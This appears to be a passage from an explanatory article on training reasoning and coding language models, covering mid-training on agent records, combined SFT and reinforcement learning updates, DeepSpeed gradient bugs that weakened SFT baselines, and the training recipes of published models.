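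The team gave models with and without mid-training the same SFT, then compared them. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, 500 billion tokens of mid-training raised Nemotron 3.5 Lightning's score from 60.7% to 64.5%. On DeepSWE, a set of longer programming tasks, 280 billion tokens raised the larger Nemotron 3.5 Super's score from 11.7% to 15.7%. Two other coding scores for Super fell by one or two points, which may be noise.

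In an earlier 100-billion-token run, the agent records made most of the difference on SWE-bench Verified. The score was 59.7% without mid-training, 60.5% with mid-training but no agent records, and 63.5% with them. These records closely resemble SFT data. They use a chat template, and the model learns to predict only the agent's own turns. (Training on the tools' replies as well lowered the score by about 10 points.)

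The 500-billion-token run included about 50 billion tokens of agent records, more than the 33 billion in the team's shorter SFT stage. Starting reinforcement learning straight after such mid-training would be a cold start by definition, but the model would already have imitated a lot of agent behaviour.

This option suits a developer who trains base models and has a large budget. The developer also has to choose the training settings carefully. At the highest of three learning rates, 100 billion tokens of mid-training lowered Lightning's score on MATH-500 from 79.7% to 61.7%.

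Singhal and colleagues also ran a short reinforcement learning test on two versions of Lightning, one with 100 billion tokens of mid-training and one without. They gave both versions the full SFT stage, then trained each with GRPO for 20 steps on the same prompts. On SWE-bench Verified, the mid-trained model's score fell from 63.2% to 63.0%, and the other's fell from 61.2% to 60.4%. During training, the mid-trained model broke the required format about a tenth as often as the other.

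The mid-trained model therefore kept its lead as reinforcement learning began. But neither model improved, so the check can't show that mid-training increases the gains from reinforcement learning. Each model was also run only once. Both models had been through 100 billion tokens of SFT, so the check can't show that mid-training makes SFT unnecessary either. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* offers better evidence on that question, since extra mathematical text let a cold start match SFT alone. A direct test for coding agents would run reinforcement learning from the same mid-trained checkpoint after no SFT, after a short SFT stage and after a full one.

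### Averaging imitation and reward updates

The Harvard team behind *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* also combined SFT and reinforcement learning in a single stage. At each step, one batch of questions produces a reinforcement learning update, and a separate batch of worked solutions produces an SFT update. Both start from the same weights $\theta_t$, and the model moves by their average:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\tfrac12\big(\Delta_{\mathrm{RL}}+\Delta_{\mathrm{SFT}}\big)$$

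Each $\Delta$ is the change computed by a separate AdamW optimiser, which scales each gradient by a running average of its recent size. If the two kinds of training shared one optimiser and the SFT gradients were ten times as large, the combined update would follow SFT almost entirely. Separate optimisers scale each kind of gradient before the two changes are averaged. They don't guarantee equal influence, because each optimiser's learning rate still affects the size of its step.

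When started from checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model, this method gave the highest pass@32 of any recipe with one worked solution per question, including SFT followed by reinforcement learning. It also avoided the drop in general benchmark scores that followed a separate SFT stage. The team's explanation is that the worked solutions contain reasoning the model would rarely sample, while the reinforcement learning updates keep the model close to its original behaviour.

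However, pass@1 was lower than after reinforcement learning alone or SFT alone, so a user who sees only one answer would be worse off. The method is most promising when a program can check many attempts and keep a correct one, as with code that has tests. Following it with ordinary reinforcement learning might make the first attempt more reliable, but someone would have to test that.

The method also needs a worked solution for every question in the SFT batches, on top of the samples for reinforcement learning. A second optimiser stores two more numbers for each weight, which takes about 8 gigabytes of memory for a 1-billion-parameter model at 32-bit precision.

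### The case for keeping the stages separate

Many other methods mix imitation and reward, and their developers often report that these methods beat SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found that software bugs had weakened the SFT models in many of these comparisons.

The more serious fault was in DeepSpeed, a library that several popular training tools use. To save memory, a program can split a batch into parts, add up their gradients and update the weights once. When DeepSpeed kept the optimiser in the computer's main memory instead of on the GPU, the optimiser received only the gradients from the first part, so a model trained on batches split into eight parts would have learned from an eighth of the examples.

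The other fault gave every part of a batch equal weight, regardless of how many tokens that part contained. If 100 tokens have an average loss of 2 and another 900 have an average loss of 1, the correct average is 1.1, but the faulty calculation gives 1.5. Fixing both faults raised the SFT score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 48.3% to 54.0% on a set of six benchmarks, and most of the gain came from the DeepSpeed fix.

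Limozin and colleagues then compared corrected SFT followed by reinforcement learning with five mixed methods. All used the same 46,000 questions, with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The table shows average percentage scores.

| Model and test | SFT, then reinforcement learning | Best mixed method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 57.0 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, science and general knowledge | 59.9 | 62.5 |
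| Llama-3.1-8B, shared subset of tests | 43.7 | 21.5 |

The sequence performed clearly better on mathematics, even with only 50 steps of reinforcement learning instead of 500. One mixed method, SRFT, performed better on science and general knowledge, so mixing may help a model keep or extend its abilities outside mathematics.

The large gap on Llama fits the earlier evidence on rare success. After SFT, reinforcement learning began with about 60% of the training reward, whereas the mixed methods began near zero and improved slowly. Qwen2.5-Math was already much better at mathematics, so it depended less on a separate first stage.

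These results weaken the general case for mixed training but don't refute the Harvard result. Limozin and colleagues did not test parallel averaging, which came later, and they measured average accuracy, where the Harvard method is also weak. The DeepSpeed fault can't explain the Harvard method's advantage in pass@32, because the Harvard team used verl, a training library without that fault.

Developers who compare cold and warm starts can run into the same problem, because a faulty or poorly configured SFT stage makes skipping it look better than it is. Limozin and colleagues lost 5.5 points when they trained the SFT model with the settings reported for SRFT, which include a learning rate ten times lower. A sensible precaution is to train the SFT model briefly with a second library and compare the losses and the sizes of the gradients, which were far too small with the DeepSpeed fault.

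### Recent practice

*Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, November 2026) describes a one-billion-parameter mathematics model whose developers chose a warm start even though a cold start looked feasible. The model scores 94.0% on AIME 2026. Its base model, when prompted to reason first, scored 15.5% on AIME 2024, almost exactly R1-Zero's starting score. R1-Zero then needed 10,400 updates. Prignano and colleagues wanted far fewer because generating long responses is slow and expensive, and they used 461.

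They began with distillation on 5.5 million solutions by another small model, VibeThinker-3B. At each position, Limite learned to match the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens, which gives more information than the one token in the written solution. The team then did a short round of DPO and two runs of reinforcement learning. By the end of the second run, the reward had stopped rising and the model was still weak in some areas of mathematics. The team added two short SFT stages aimed at those areas, followed by a final run of reinforcement learning.

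They added the later SFT mainly because, in their experience, reinforcement learning mostly strengthens behaviour the model already shows, while SFT can introduce new skills. SFT also steadied training, which had become unstable at their high learning rates. To keep SFT from undoing earlier progress, they included the model's own solutions among the examples and averaged the weights from before and after each stage. This averaging resembles the Harvard method, but it combines whole models once per stage instead of updates at every step.

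The table compares this route with others from developers who have published theirs.

| Model | Training after text prediction | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | Human examples might limit exploration |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | An open baseline for research |
| DeepSeek-R1 | SFT on rewritten R1-Zero responses, reinforcement learning, more SFT, more reinforcement learning | Readable, conversational reasoning for users |
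| Limite 1B | Distillation, DPO, then reinforcement learning with short SFT stages in between | Fewer costly updates; new skills |
| Nemotron 3.5 (NVIDIA's experiments) | SFT after mid-training, then a brief check with reinforcement learning | Short SFT leaves more room for later gains |

The two true cold starts were mainly for research, and DeepSeek added SFT when it wanted a product. Five models are too few to show how common cold starts are among released models, and none of these reports covers how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google train their main models.

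Mid-training is easier to find in recent coding models. Singhal and colleagues list Qwen3-Coder-Next, GLM-5, Kimi-Dev and Composer 2 as examples, with mid-training stages of hundreds of billions of tokens or more. Kimi-Dev's developers found that a mid-trained model needed far less SFT than the raw base model to reach the same agentic performance.

Most developers disclose less than that about this stage. The GLM-5 report gives a total of about 1.55 trillion tokens but not the details of the recipe. The Qwen3-Coder-Next report recommends combining code changes with agent records but doesn't explain exactly how.
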